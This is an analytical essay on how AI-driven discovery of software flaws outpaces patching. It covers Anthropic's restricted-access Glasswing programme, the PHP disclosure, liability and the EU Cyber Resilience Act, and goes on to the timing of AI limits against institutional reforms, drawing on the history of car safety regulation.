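Like curl, many software projects now receive genuine reports of security flaws faster than their maintainers can fix them, because AI models have become very good at finding these flaws. Maintainers and criminals can both use this ability. Keeping the models from criminals therefore only gives defenders more time, and the value of that time depends on how much software they fix before criminals get similar tools.

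### From discovery to installation

Someone who discovers a flaw normally reports it privately to the people who maintain the software. They write a correction, called a patch, and release it, and then each user has to install it. Until then, an attacker who knows about the flaw can use it against that user. The attacker may have discovered it independently or learned about it from the patch, which shows anyone who studies it what needed correcting. For each user,

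days of exposure = day the user installs the patch − day an attacker can first use the flaw

If the patch is installed first, the exposure is zero.

Suppose a researcher reports a flaw on day 0, the maintainers release a patch on day 30, and a company installs it on day 90. If an attacker takes five days to study the patch and learn how to exploit the flaw, the company is exposed for 55 days. If an attacker finds the flaw independently on day 10, the company is exposed for 80 days.

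| Change | Exposure if the attacker learns from the patch | Exposure if the attacker finds the flaw alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55 days | 80 days |
| Maintainers take 15 days to write the patch instead of 30 | 55 days | 65 days |
| The company installs the patch in 2 days instead of 60 | 0 days | 22 days |
| A limit on AI delays the attacker's own discovery to day 40 | 55 days | 55 days |

Faster repair doesn't protect against attackers who wait for the patch, because they can start earlier too. A limit on AI that delays attackers in finding the flaw themselves stops helping soon after the patch comes out. It would help more if it also kept them from using AI to study patches. If studying the patch took 20 days instead of five, the company would be exposed for 40 days instead of 55.

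Attackers seem to rely heavily on published patches. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's threat researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The researchers attribute the increase to attackers quickly exploiting selected high-risk flaws, most of them already public, and say hackers are getting better at using AI to study patches. Users are often slow to install patches. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier, and English hospitals that hadn't installed the patch had to cancel thousands of appointments.

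### More reports than repairs

The number of known, unrepaired flaws grows whenever reports arrive faster than repairs:

backlog at the end = backlog at the start + new reports − repairs

Reports of software flaws rose sharply in 2026. VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, counted 100,222 new entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities by 13 November (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Another count was 97,664 a day later, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck believes AI-assisted searching accounts for most of the rise. Microsoft alone fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to the security news site Krebs on Security.

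By VulnCheck's count, attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws. That share has stayed steady, so twice as many flaws means twice as many exploited ones, or roughly 1,400 instead of 670. Google's researchers count far fewer, but their figures are also rising. Because so few flaws are exploited, a company needn't treat every patch as an emergency. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, advises security teams to prioritize flaws by whether attackers are using them, whether the affected system is exposed and how much damage a break-in would do, because severity scores alone are a poor guide.

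The best public record of a backlog of unfixed flaws covers those that Anthropic's models found in open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

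Over those months, Anthropic sent about 149 reports a week and maintainers released about 23 patches a week. Even if the reports had stopped in November, clearing the backlog at that rate would have taken nearly four years.

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports in the backlog without an outside check, often because maintainers had asked for every finding, and warns that these may include false alarms. Even more candidate flaws have yet to be reviewed. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 by November, and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376.

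### What restricted access gained

In April 2026 Anthropic had an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Anthropic would keep the model from the public and offer it to defenders. The first users were 11 partners, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic meant this capability limit to give them time to repair their software before attackers had a similar tool.

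The programme worked best for organisations that could repair their own code. According to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month or so. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Mozilla can write a patch and send it straight to its users. Volunteer maintainers of open-source software had much less capacity, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

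The defenders' advantage could never last long, and Anthropic said at the launch that such capabilities would soon spread. By June it was offering the public Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with safeguards, though the government briefly forced it to withdraw the model. In October, *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had played a key role in finding two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs most websites. The defenders therefore had a lead of a few months over other users of AI, and the best open-weight models are only some months further behind.

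Even during those months, the lead wasn't exclusive. VulnCheck describes a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that another AI security firm, AISLE, had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. By November, Anthropic had marked 1,654 of the 7,349 entries in its public ledger as duplicates. Some may be repeats within Anthropic's own list, but if defenders often find the same flaws, attackers with similar tools probably will too. In 2017, before AI could do this work, RAND researchers estimated that outsiders would rediscover only about 6% of a stock of secret flaws within a year.

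Anthropic has widened access in steps, adding about 150 organisations in June and letting business customers scan their code with Mythos 5 in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) points out that these customers receive the model's findings without direct access to the model. This arrangement protects many more companies while giving a dishonest customer less to misuse. In October Anthropic replaced the original programme with three tiers of access for vetted security professionals.

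### The dispute over Glasswing's results

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, is the programme's most persistent critic. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) cites his count of 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic's total findings grew by 11,813 between early September and early November, while the number marked as fixed grew by 15.

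Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, thinks this criticism is partly fair and partly based on a misreading. The ledger's count of 217 is narrower than the count of 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a patch. Neither count includes the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products, and those fixes may be most of the benefit. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck ends its critique by advertising its own products.

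Garrity found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. The average rate of 1.4% would give about six. But the number could be low because attackers didn't want the flaws or because maintainers patched them in time, which is what a defensive programme is meant to achieve.

The criticism about maintainers' workload is harder to answer. By early November, curl had published 34 reports from Anthropic. Its maintainers had rejected 19 as not security flaws, rated six low severity and were still assessing nine. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Inflated ratings waste time because maintainers first read the reports rated most serious.

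Checking reports before sending them reduces the burden on maintainers. Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted search in which each finding is verified before it is reported. This has produced reports of 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. A much smaller share of Anthropic's findings has been fixed, but many more in total. Since 26 October, curl has handled reports of low and medium severity in public. This lets more people help, but the less dangerous flaws are no longer kept secret.

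### PHP's 71 days

The PHP flaws show how repairs can stall even after people know about a problem. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that one of the flaws first came up in a 2024 security audit. PHP's small security team worried that every possible fix would break websites or other software, and nobody had yet shown that the flaw was critical. Work on it started and stopped for months. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported both flaws with evidence of their full impact, and the team made the repair its top priority. It released the patches 71 days later, on 21 October.

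By then the secret was coming out. Rumours spread on social media, Calif published a video by mistake, and, according to the PHP Foundation, the company Chainguard released software containing the patch before the agreed time. Scribner (2026) reports in *Black October* that governments and companies took websites offline on 21 October while they installed the patch. Cisco's security researchers estimate that about half of the vulnerable systems may never get it.

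Restricting Mythos wouldn't have kept these flaws secret, since OpenAI and two security companies also found them. As more people find the same flaws, Anthropic plans to publish details sooner. From January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* replaces the 90-day deadline with 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. A shorter deadline pressures slow companies and gives users earlier warning, but it also informs attackers. PHP's 71-day repair would have missed the new deadline even with the 14-day extension the policy allows, though Anthropic can make exceptions for unusually complex repairs.

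### Paying people to repair shared software

Companies all over the world use PHP without paying for it. Each benefits from repairs that others fund, so each has a reason not to contribute. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which invests public money in open-source software, paid for PHP's 2024 audit. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) reports that the budget covered only the most critical parts of the code. The shortage of people with the time and authority to act on an audit's findings was bigger than the shortage of money.

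In May 2026 the PHP Foundation (2026) announced an initial six-month grant from Alpha-Omega, a fund that supports open-source security, to pay for a security team. *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (PHP Foundation, 2026) reports that the engineer funded by the grant had hardly been able to work on PHP itself in the first month because other PHP software also needed help. In September the foundation temporarily added a second person to handle the growing number of reports. Core developers need deep knowledge of the code, and a newcomer on a six-month grant may have only just acquired it when the money runs out.

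At Glasswing's launch, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using its model, but only $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. A further $35 million fund in August also consisted of credits. Maintainers can use credits to help draft patches, but not to cover their living expenses. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, $4 million pays for 20 engineers for one year, while Anthropic has reported flaws in 680 projects.

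Paid maintenance also protects against contributors who plant malicious code. In 2024 an engineer discovered that a contributor had hidden a back door in XZ Utils, a compression program that many Linux systems use. The contributor had spent about two years winning the trust of the program's overworked volunteer maintainer.

### Automatic updates and the cost of haste

Automatic updates shorten the last step, from release to installation. Web browsers install most of their own patches, so Firefox's 271 repairs reached users who didn't know about them. Website owners are more cautious about updating a language like PHP because a new version can break their site. Automatic updates also can't help when no patch exists. Of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP in October, at least 758,000 used versions that PHP's developers no longer support.

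A faulty update can do a lot of damage when computers install it untested. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, grounding flights and delaying operations. Attackers can also take over the update system itself, as they did in 2017 with a Ukrainian accounting program.

Whether a company should test a patch before installing it depends on whether attackers are already using the flaw. Suppose an outage would cost the company £500,000 and a break-in £1 million. An untested patch has a 2% chance of causing an outage, which a week of testing cuts to 0.2%. During that week, the chance of a break-in is 0.05% for an ordinary flaw and 5% for one that attackers are already using.

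| Expected cost | Install at once | Test for a week |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flaw | £10,000 | £1,500 |
| Flaw under attack | £10,000 | £51,000 |

Makers can reduce both costs by sending an update to 1% of machines first and stopping if those machines fail.

A series of outages in November 2026 drew attention to this trade-off. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists the causes each organisation gave. Microsoft blamed its outage on 11 November partly on a defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer. Two days later a malfunction at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase had a software bug on 16 November, and Apple blamed an internal update the next day. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages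 were linked or caused by a cyberattack.

Only the National Security Agency's outage, on 17 November, has a reported connection to flaws found with AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that after the PHP patching some systems did "not come back up" as expected. The agency said the network went down during scheduled routine maintenance. Both accounts can be true, since installing patches is part of maintenance, but one official's remark is weak evidence that AI is causing outages.

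### Makers' duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts more of the work on companies that sell software and connected devices. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. From 11 December 2027, they may not launch a product with a known exploitable flaw. They will also have to supply free security updates for the product's expected life, generally at least five years. Where suitable, products must install these updates automatically unless the user opts out. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

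The Act also addresses the problem of companies using open-source software without contributing to it. A maker that finds a flaw in an open-source component must tell its maintainers and share any patch it has written. Volunteers who don't sell their software are exempt, and foundations that support such projects have lighter duties and face no fines. Maintainers may get more reports, but some should come with a patch written by a paid engineer.

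All of this applies whether a person or an AI model found the flaw. But most of the Act's duties won't cover devices already on sale before December 2027 unless the maker changes them substantially, and the Act doesn't require a shop that runs its own website to install anything. Dozens of security experts also warned in 2023, when the law was still a draft, that early reports would give governments a list of unpatched flaws, which spies could steal or the governments could use themselves. The main duties start in a year, so nobody can measure their effect yet.

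### Who should pay for a break-in

Fines don't compensate victims. Some victims can get compensation under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which lets a court hold a maker liable when a product becomes unsafe for lack of a security update. But a business that loses a week of sales can't claim under it. In the United States, software licences usually disclaim most liability. In 2023 the Biden administration proposed that Congress limit such disclaimers while protecting makers that follow secure practices, but Congress had not passed such a law when the administration left office.

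Software makers object that all complex software has flaws, so strict liability would punish careful companies as well as careless ones. Sometimes another party could also have prevented the loss more cheaply than the maker. In March 2017 the maintainers of Apache Struts, a free tool for building web applications, released a patch for a critical flaw. The credit bureau Equifax failed to install it on one of its systems, and over the following months intruders copied the records of about 147 million people. Equifax later agreed to pay at least $575 million. Making the maintainers pay would have achieved nothing, since they had already released the patch.

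Courts could instead assign the loss to whoever caused the delay. In the earlier example, where an attacker finds the flaw on day 10, the company is exposed for 20 days before the patch comes out and 60 days after. The maker could be liable for losses in the first period if it was slow to repair the flaw, and the company could be liable for losses in the second, once it has had a reasonable time to test the patch. A large company can install patches that quickly, but a dentist with one old computer probably can't, so for small users the duty to patch would have to stay with whoever sells or manages the system.

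## Obstacles to institutional reform and the order of measures

The US Congress didn't adopt the Biden administration's proposal on software liability, which might have led software makers to patch more flaws. Reforms like this often fail even when their benefits exceed their costs, and those that succeed can take years. A limit on the technology can often start sooner, so the timing of measures can matter as much as the choice between them.

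### Why a worthwhile reform can fail

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a reform would save 10 million customers £3 a year each and cost five companies £4 million a year each, for a net gain of £10 million a year. Each company would have a reason to spend up to £4 million a year fighting it, but few customers would spend an evening campaigning to save £3. Stock exchanges that earn their money by selling speed have the same advantage over investors who lose a fraction of a penny per share.

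The same imbalance affects limits on technology. *Law Proofing the Future* uses Olson's argument to oppose technology-specific laws, which large companies help to shape and can afford to comply with. Mississippi, for example, required social media platforms to verify their users' ages. Bluesky, a small rival to the big platforms, withdrew from the state, and Mastodon, another small rival, said it didn't have the means to comply.

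Politicians' incentives also favour laws about AI. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) count more than 1,200 AI bills in US state legislatures in 2025, almost 150 of which became law. They point out that one prominent "AI bill" can win more votes than a series of fixes to the rules of separate industries, each with its own lobbyists.

Reform is easier when an organised group also stands to gain. Price Fishback and Shawn Kantor argue that American states adopted workers' compensation partly because many employers wanted it. Injured workers had begun to win more often in court, and a fixed scale of payments made employers' costs more predictable. Scam victims in Britain now have a wealthy ally in the banks, which want social media platforms to share the cost of scams.

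A government can also compensate the losers. In the example, covering the five companies' losses for two years would cost £40 million, which the customers' savings would exceed within 16 months. But compensation rewards companies for having profited from a bad rule.

### Rules without an enforcer

A reform also needs an agency with the power and staff to enforce it. Suppose 400 firms are breaking a rule, and an agency has ten investigators who can each finish four cases a year. The agency catches one firm in ten. As with price-fixing, the fine has to outweigh the low chance of being caught, so it must exceed ten times what a firm saves by cheating. With 20 investigators, it only has to exceed five times the savings. In practice, extra investigators may deter more cheating than this calculation implies because, as Curl and Rozenshtein note, the certainty of punishment deters people much more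 than its severity.

In *Why Is Tech Regulation so Hard?*, published in The Regulatory Review, Ido Sivan-Sevilla, who teaches computer science and public policy, argues that regulation is weak because rules are vague, outsiders can't monitor companies, and compliance threatens the companies' profits. He also argues that regulators have less expertise than the firms they oversee, lobbyists influence every stage of policy, and society has come to depend on the existing systems. He rejects the common explanation, known as the pacing problem, that technology simply moves faster than the law.

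In one of his examples, Britain's data protection authority found violations in the online advertising industry but hesitated to stop them. This is good evidence for his view, because the regulator understood the technology well enough to find the problem. In another case, researchers at New York University tried to study how Facebook delivers advertisements, and Facebook shut down their accounts.

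Sivan-Sevilla wants legal requirements precise enough for software to check automatically, and a formal role for academics, campaign groups and whistleblowers in monitoring. He also points to the EU, which let the European Commission enforce two major platform laws itself because national data protection authorities had been weak. Precise requirements are easier to enforce, but companies can satisfy the wording while defeating the purpose, and the wording needs more frequent updates.

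### Fifteen uncovered months

Suppose a government restricts access to a voice-cloning model, and criminals get an equivalent tool nine months later. A reform that makes banks refund victims takes 24 months to draft, pass and put into practice. Neither measure protects customers for the 15 months in between:

months uncovered = month the reform takes effect − month the limit stops working

If the reform is ready first, the gap is zero. The table assumes losses of £1 million in each uncovered month.

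| Plan | Limit works until | Reform takes effect | Uncovered | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start both now | Month 9 | Month 24 | 15 months | £15 million |
| Make the limit last three months longer | Month 12 | Month 24 | 12 months | £12 million |
| Start the reform six months earlier | Month 9 | Month 18 | 9 months | £9 million |
| Start the reform only when the limit fails | Month 9 | Month 33 | 24 months | £24 million |

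A stronger limit helps if it stays effective until the reform is ready, for example by also covering the companies most likely to release a substitute. Making the limit stricter for the same nine months doesn't prevent losses in the 15 months after it. The limit also has to prevent more losses than it imposes on honest users. If it prevents £800,000 of losses a month and costs honest users £300,000, extending it makes sense. If criminals find substitutes and it now prevents only £200,000, the government should drop it, even though the reform isn't ready.

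Starting the reform earlier risks wasted work if the harm never appears. Suppose preparing early costs £2 million and the harm has a 50% chance of appearing. Starting six months early then saves £3 million on average, which is more than it costs. The case for starting early is stronger if the reform would be useful even without the harm, as a refund rule would be. If losses grow over time, an earlier reform also prevents larger losses than a longer limit does, because it removes the last of the months covered by neither measure rather than the first.

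Temporary compensation moves the £15 million loss from victims to taxpayers or to an industry that pays a levy, but it doesn't shorten the gap and could make people less careful. It suits financial losses with identifiable victims. Britain's voluntary refund code was somewhat similar, but it lasted five years and didn't cover customers of banks that hadn't joined.

Curl and Rozenshtein propose that policymakers choose between such measures by first specifying the harm, then deciding how to intervene, and then picking the actor best placed to prevent it, from chip makers to users. Prevention matters most when harm is fast or irreversible, since compensation comes too late. When harm is slower and reparable, responding afterwards lets the government learn from real cases. They also recommend strengthening defences over restricting attackers' tools where possible. Nuclear weapons are an exception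 because no adequate defence against them exists.

Under this approach, policymakers would respond to voice-cloning fraud by starting early on the refund rule and providing compensation, and to a model that could help someone make a pathogen by limiting it for longer. The method helps more with choosing a measure than with getting it adopted. It also leaves hard trade-offs to policymakers, as Curl and Rozenshtein acknowledge.

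New harms may also arrive faster than a government can respond. If a new harm appears every 12 months and a legislature works on one reform at a time, taking 24 months for each, then after ten years it will have faced ten harms and completed five reforms. Gabe and Shimi (2026), in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, argue that society has lost its ability to absorb such shocks consistently. They say destructive uses of a technology are easier to find than constructive ones, so each new technology brings a period of harm before institutions learn to handle it. New technologies do bring such a period, but it isn't clear that it used to be shorter, since governments took many decades to deal with the dangers of the car.

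### From the red flag to the seat belt

Britain began by severely restricting the vehicle. The Locomotive Act 1865, written for heavy steam engines, limited them to 4 mph in the country and 2 mph in towns, and required someone to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament dropped the flag in 1878, and in 1896 it exempted light vehicles from the walking escort and raised their speed limit to 14 mph. The early limits must have prevented some deaths, but they gave British engineers little reason to develop cars while French and German companies were already selling them.

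The rules around the car came much later. From 1904 drivers needed a licence, but they could buy one without taking a test. The Road Traffic Act 1930 abolished the speed limit for cars and made drivers insure themselves against injuring other people. Before then, an injured pedestrian could win in court and collect nothing because the driver had no money. Driving tests for new drivers and a 30 mph limit in built-up areas followed in 1935. Road deaths fell from 7,343 in 1934 to 6,502 in 1935, but Britain was also installing pedestrian crossings, so the effects are hard to separate.

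Death totals are a poor measure over longer periods because people drive much more than they used to. American records of deaths per distance travelled go back to 1921.

| Year | US road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|
| 1921 | 24.1 |
| 1940 | 10.9 |
| 1960 | 5.1 |
| 1966 | 5.5 |
| 1990 | 2.1 |
| 2014 | 1.1 |
| 2023 | 1.3 |

Britain's rate fell from about 16.5 in 1949 to about 0.5 in 2023.

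American road deaths per mile driven fell by 79% between 1921 and 1960, before the federal government set any general safety standards for cars. Over those years, states introduced licences and traffic signals, engineers built better roads, and drivers gained experience. Manufacturers also improved brakes and tyres on their own, so changes outside the car were not the only cause of the decline.

In the early 1960s the rate began to rise again. In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the lawyer Ralph Nader attacked carmakers for neglecting safety. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and in March 1966 its president had to apologise before a Senate subcommittee. That September a new law gave the federal government power to set safety standards for cars. The scandal had overcome the kind of obstacle Olson described. The first standards required seat belts, padded interiors and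 steering columns that collapse in a crash, without making cars any slower.

The rate fell by 80% between 1966 and 2014, but this alone doesn't prove that the standards worked. It fell by about 3.4% a year on average, slightly less than the 4% a year between 1921 and 1960. Congress also passed a law in 1966 that pushed states to improve roads, licensing and driver training.

Charles Kahane of the US road safety agency made a better estimate by studying how each safety feature affected people's chances of surviving a crash. Kahane concluded that by 2012, vehicle improvements had cut occupants' risk of death by 56% compared with the late 1950s. That reduction alone would have lowered the 1960 rate of 5.1 to about 2.2. The actual rate in 2012 was about 1.1, so changes other than vehicle safety seem to have roughly halved it again. This split is approximate because Kahane's estimate excludes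 pedestrians and includes features that manufacturers added voluntarily.

The split also hides how much the two kinds of measure depended on each other. Seat belts account for more than half of the lives saved in Kahane's estimate, but in the early 1980s only about 14% of Americans wore them. States began requiring belt use in 1984, and by 2012 it had reached 86%. The economist Sam Peltzman warned in 1975 that drivers in safer cars would take more risks and cancel the benefit, but later studies of belt laws mostly found little or no such effect.

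Roads allow a cleaner comparison because the same cars travel on different kinds of road. American interstate highways, which separate opposing traffic and have no junctions at road level, have roughly half the national death rate per mile, despite higher speeds. They also have few pedestrians, which explains part of the difference. Bhagwant Persaud and colleagues found that injury crashes fell by about three-quarters at American junctions after engineers replaced signals or stop signs with roundabouts. Roundabouts protect people in old cars immediately, while a new vehicle standard takes years to reach most cars on the road.

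### What courts can do without new laws

Gregory Dickinson's article *Law Proofing the Future* uses the history of the elevator to argue for patience. Nineteenth-century courts applied the ordinary duty of reasonable care to elevators. Legislatures then added detailed rules, some of which look absurd today. For example, Minnesota required licensed elevator attendants only in cities of more than 50,000 people, a rule that benefited the attendants' union more than it protected passengers.

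Dickinson concludes from such cases that lawmakers should prefer general rules, accept that they can't foresee a technology's effects, let courts adapt existing law, and allow innovation until it causes demonstrable harm. He accepts the pacing problem that Sivan-Sevilla rejects, and thinks it counts against detailed legislation. By the time an agency has finished its analysis and prepared for lawsuits, its rule may describe a technology that no longer exists. Both writers worry that companies will capture their regulators, but Sivan-Sevilla would strengthen the regulators and Dickinson would give them less to do.

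The history of the car gives this approach mixed support. In 1895 a Wisconsin court dismissed a claim against an elevator manufacturer, partly because the victim had no contract with the company. In 1916 New York's highest court abandoned that requirement for cars, letting a driver sue Buick over a defective wheel even though he had bought the car from a dealer. The courts fixed the general law without new legislation, and the change applied to far more than cars.

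But courts can be slow too. In 1966 a federal appeals court ruled that General Motors had no duty to design a car that protected its occupants in a collision. Another appeals court disagreed two years later, after federal standards had taken effect. More than 1.5 million Americans had died on the roads by 1966, and damages can't reverse a death. General standards can also be too vague. Montana replaced its daytime speed limit for cars with a duty to drive reasonably in 1995, but the state's supreme court struck the rule down in 1998 because drivers couldn't tell what it required. Dickinson himself notes that most drivers prefer a posted limit.

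Courts are therefore most useful early on, when nobody knows which detailed rule would work and the harm is small enough to compensate. Detailed rules become more attractive once the same injury has happened many times for the same reason.

### Reforming institutions that use AI

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for more ambitious changes to institutions in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. They build on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compared AI with electricity and the internet, and object to two opposite positions. The first is that superintelligence will remove every practical obstacle, which they attribute to many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics. The second is that existing professions and procedures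 are fixed and AI must fit around them.

Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up the discovery of drugs but clinical trials still take years. They see this as a reason to ask whether trials could be faster without becoming less safe, though some people see it as a reason to expect little from AI. They favour many kinds of defence against AI risks, and consider resilience the most neglected. They accept that slowing a technology can give people time to shape its effects, but warn that preserving the status quo can become a goal in itself.

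The slowness Kapoor and colleagues describe affects harmful uses of AI less than protective ones. A hospital or a bank's fraud department needs approval, training and new procedures before it adopts an AI tool, whereas a fraudster can start using one the same afternoon. Institutional slowness therefore doesn't guarantee enough time to adapt, and it can let harmful uses get ahead of protective ones. This strengthens the case for starting reforms early, as Kapoor and colleagues want, but also for some limits on AI while those reforms are under way.

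In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) doubt that institutions can safely rely on AI while they adapt. They use "institution" more broadly than this report does, to mean both the rules and the shared norms of a field such as law, higher education or journalism. They think institutions survive because the people inside them build expertise, argue about decisions and develop a common purpose.

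Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI weakens all of this because people who hand skilled work to a machine lose the skill, automated decisions remove moments when someone might have objected, and working with a machine replaces contact with colleagues. They acknowledge that some scholars think AI could make a bureaucracy more transparent if people remained accountable and could verify its work. They reply that financial and political pressure usually corrupts such safeguards, and they call current AI systems a "death sentence" for civic institutions.

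That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Several institutions have already adapted to AI: universities are bringing back supervised exams, the US National Institutes of Health capped applications, and one British bank hired more staff to prevent fraud. But AI put pressure on these institutions from outside, and Hartzog and Silbey are mainly concerned with AI doing the work inside them, so these cases only partly answer their argument. A regulator that lets a model draft its rules for ten years could end up with nobody who remembers why a rule exists or can tell when it has stopped working. If they are right about even part of this, reform gets harder the longer it is delayed, and agencies should keep enough people doing the work themselves to be able to change how it is done.

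### Limits that delay reform

A limit on an AI tool can give politicians an excuse to leave a bad rule in place. In the voice-cloning example, waiting for the limit to fail before starting the reform added nine months without protection. Similarly, a school district that bans chatbots on its own devices can appear to have dealt with cheating while take-home essays still count towards grades.

American competition law has a precedent for treating one measure as a reason to do without another. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court reasoned that antitrust enforcement tends to add little where regulation already protects competition. Bietti disagrees in *How Not to Regulate Digital Platforms*, arguing that antitrust cases, merger control and industry rules should be used together. Bietti also wants governments to experiment, because solutions for today's platforms may not work for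 future ones.

A legislature can reduce the risk of delay by setting a date for the reform in the same law that creates the limit. An expiry date for the limit adds pressure to finish the reform, but it is dangerous if the reform runs late, because the limit could lapse before the reform is ready. In 2025, for example, the US government ordered a replacement for its DNA screening rules and then missed its own deadline. A safer law would keep the limit until the reform takes effect, if the limit still works, and require officials to report any delay publicly.

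### Resilience as a reason to release

A company can also use resilience as an excuse to release a dangerous tool, arguing that criminals will soon get a similar one anyway and society has to adapt. If it releases the tool 15 months before the defences are ready, it has created that gap itself, and banks, schools or volunteer programmers suffer the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded this when they argued that safety isn't a property of the model.

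Carmakers used a similar argument. For decades before 1966, they and the safety groups they supported mostly blamed drivers for crashes and called for better training and enforcement. Better driving would have saved lives, but the emphasis on drivers drew attention away from rigid steering columns, which could kill people in crashes they might otherwise have survived.

"Resilience" can also mean leaving individuals to protect themselves. A contributor to the Imagining the Digital Future Center argues that resilience has to be institutional, legal and collective, or it will be fragile and unequal. For example, advice to be more suspicious mainly helps customers who can already recognise a cloned voice, while a refund rule also protects those who can't.

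The opposite mistake is to demand complete readiness before any release. Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. If that is right, each year of waiting for perfect rules leads to avoidable deaths. People also often can't tell which defences they need until they see a tool in use, and some institutions won't change until they have to.

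A company's actions are better evidence than its arguments of whether it is using resilience as an excuse to release early. It can warn the affected institutions before the release, give them early access, pay for part of their extra work, and delay the most dangerous functions until the defences are in place. These steps take money or time, so a company that only wants to release early has a reason to avoid them.
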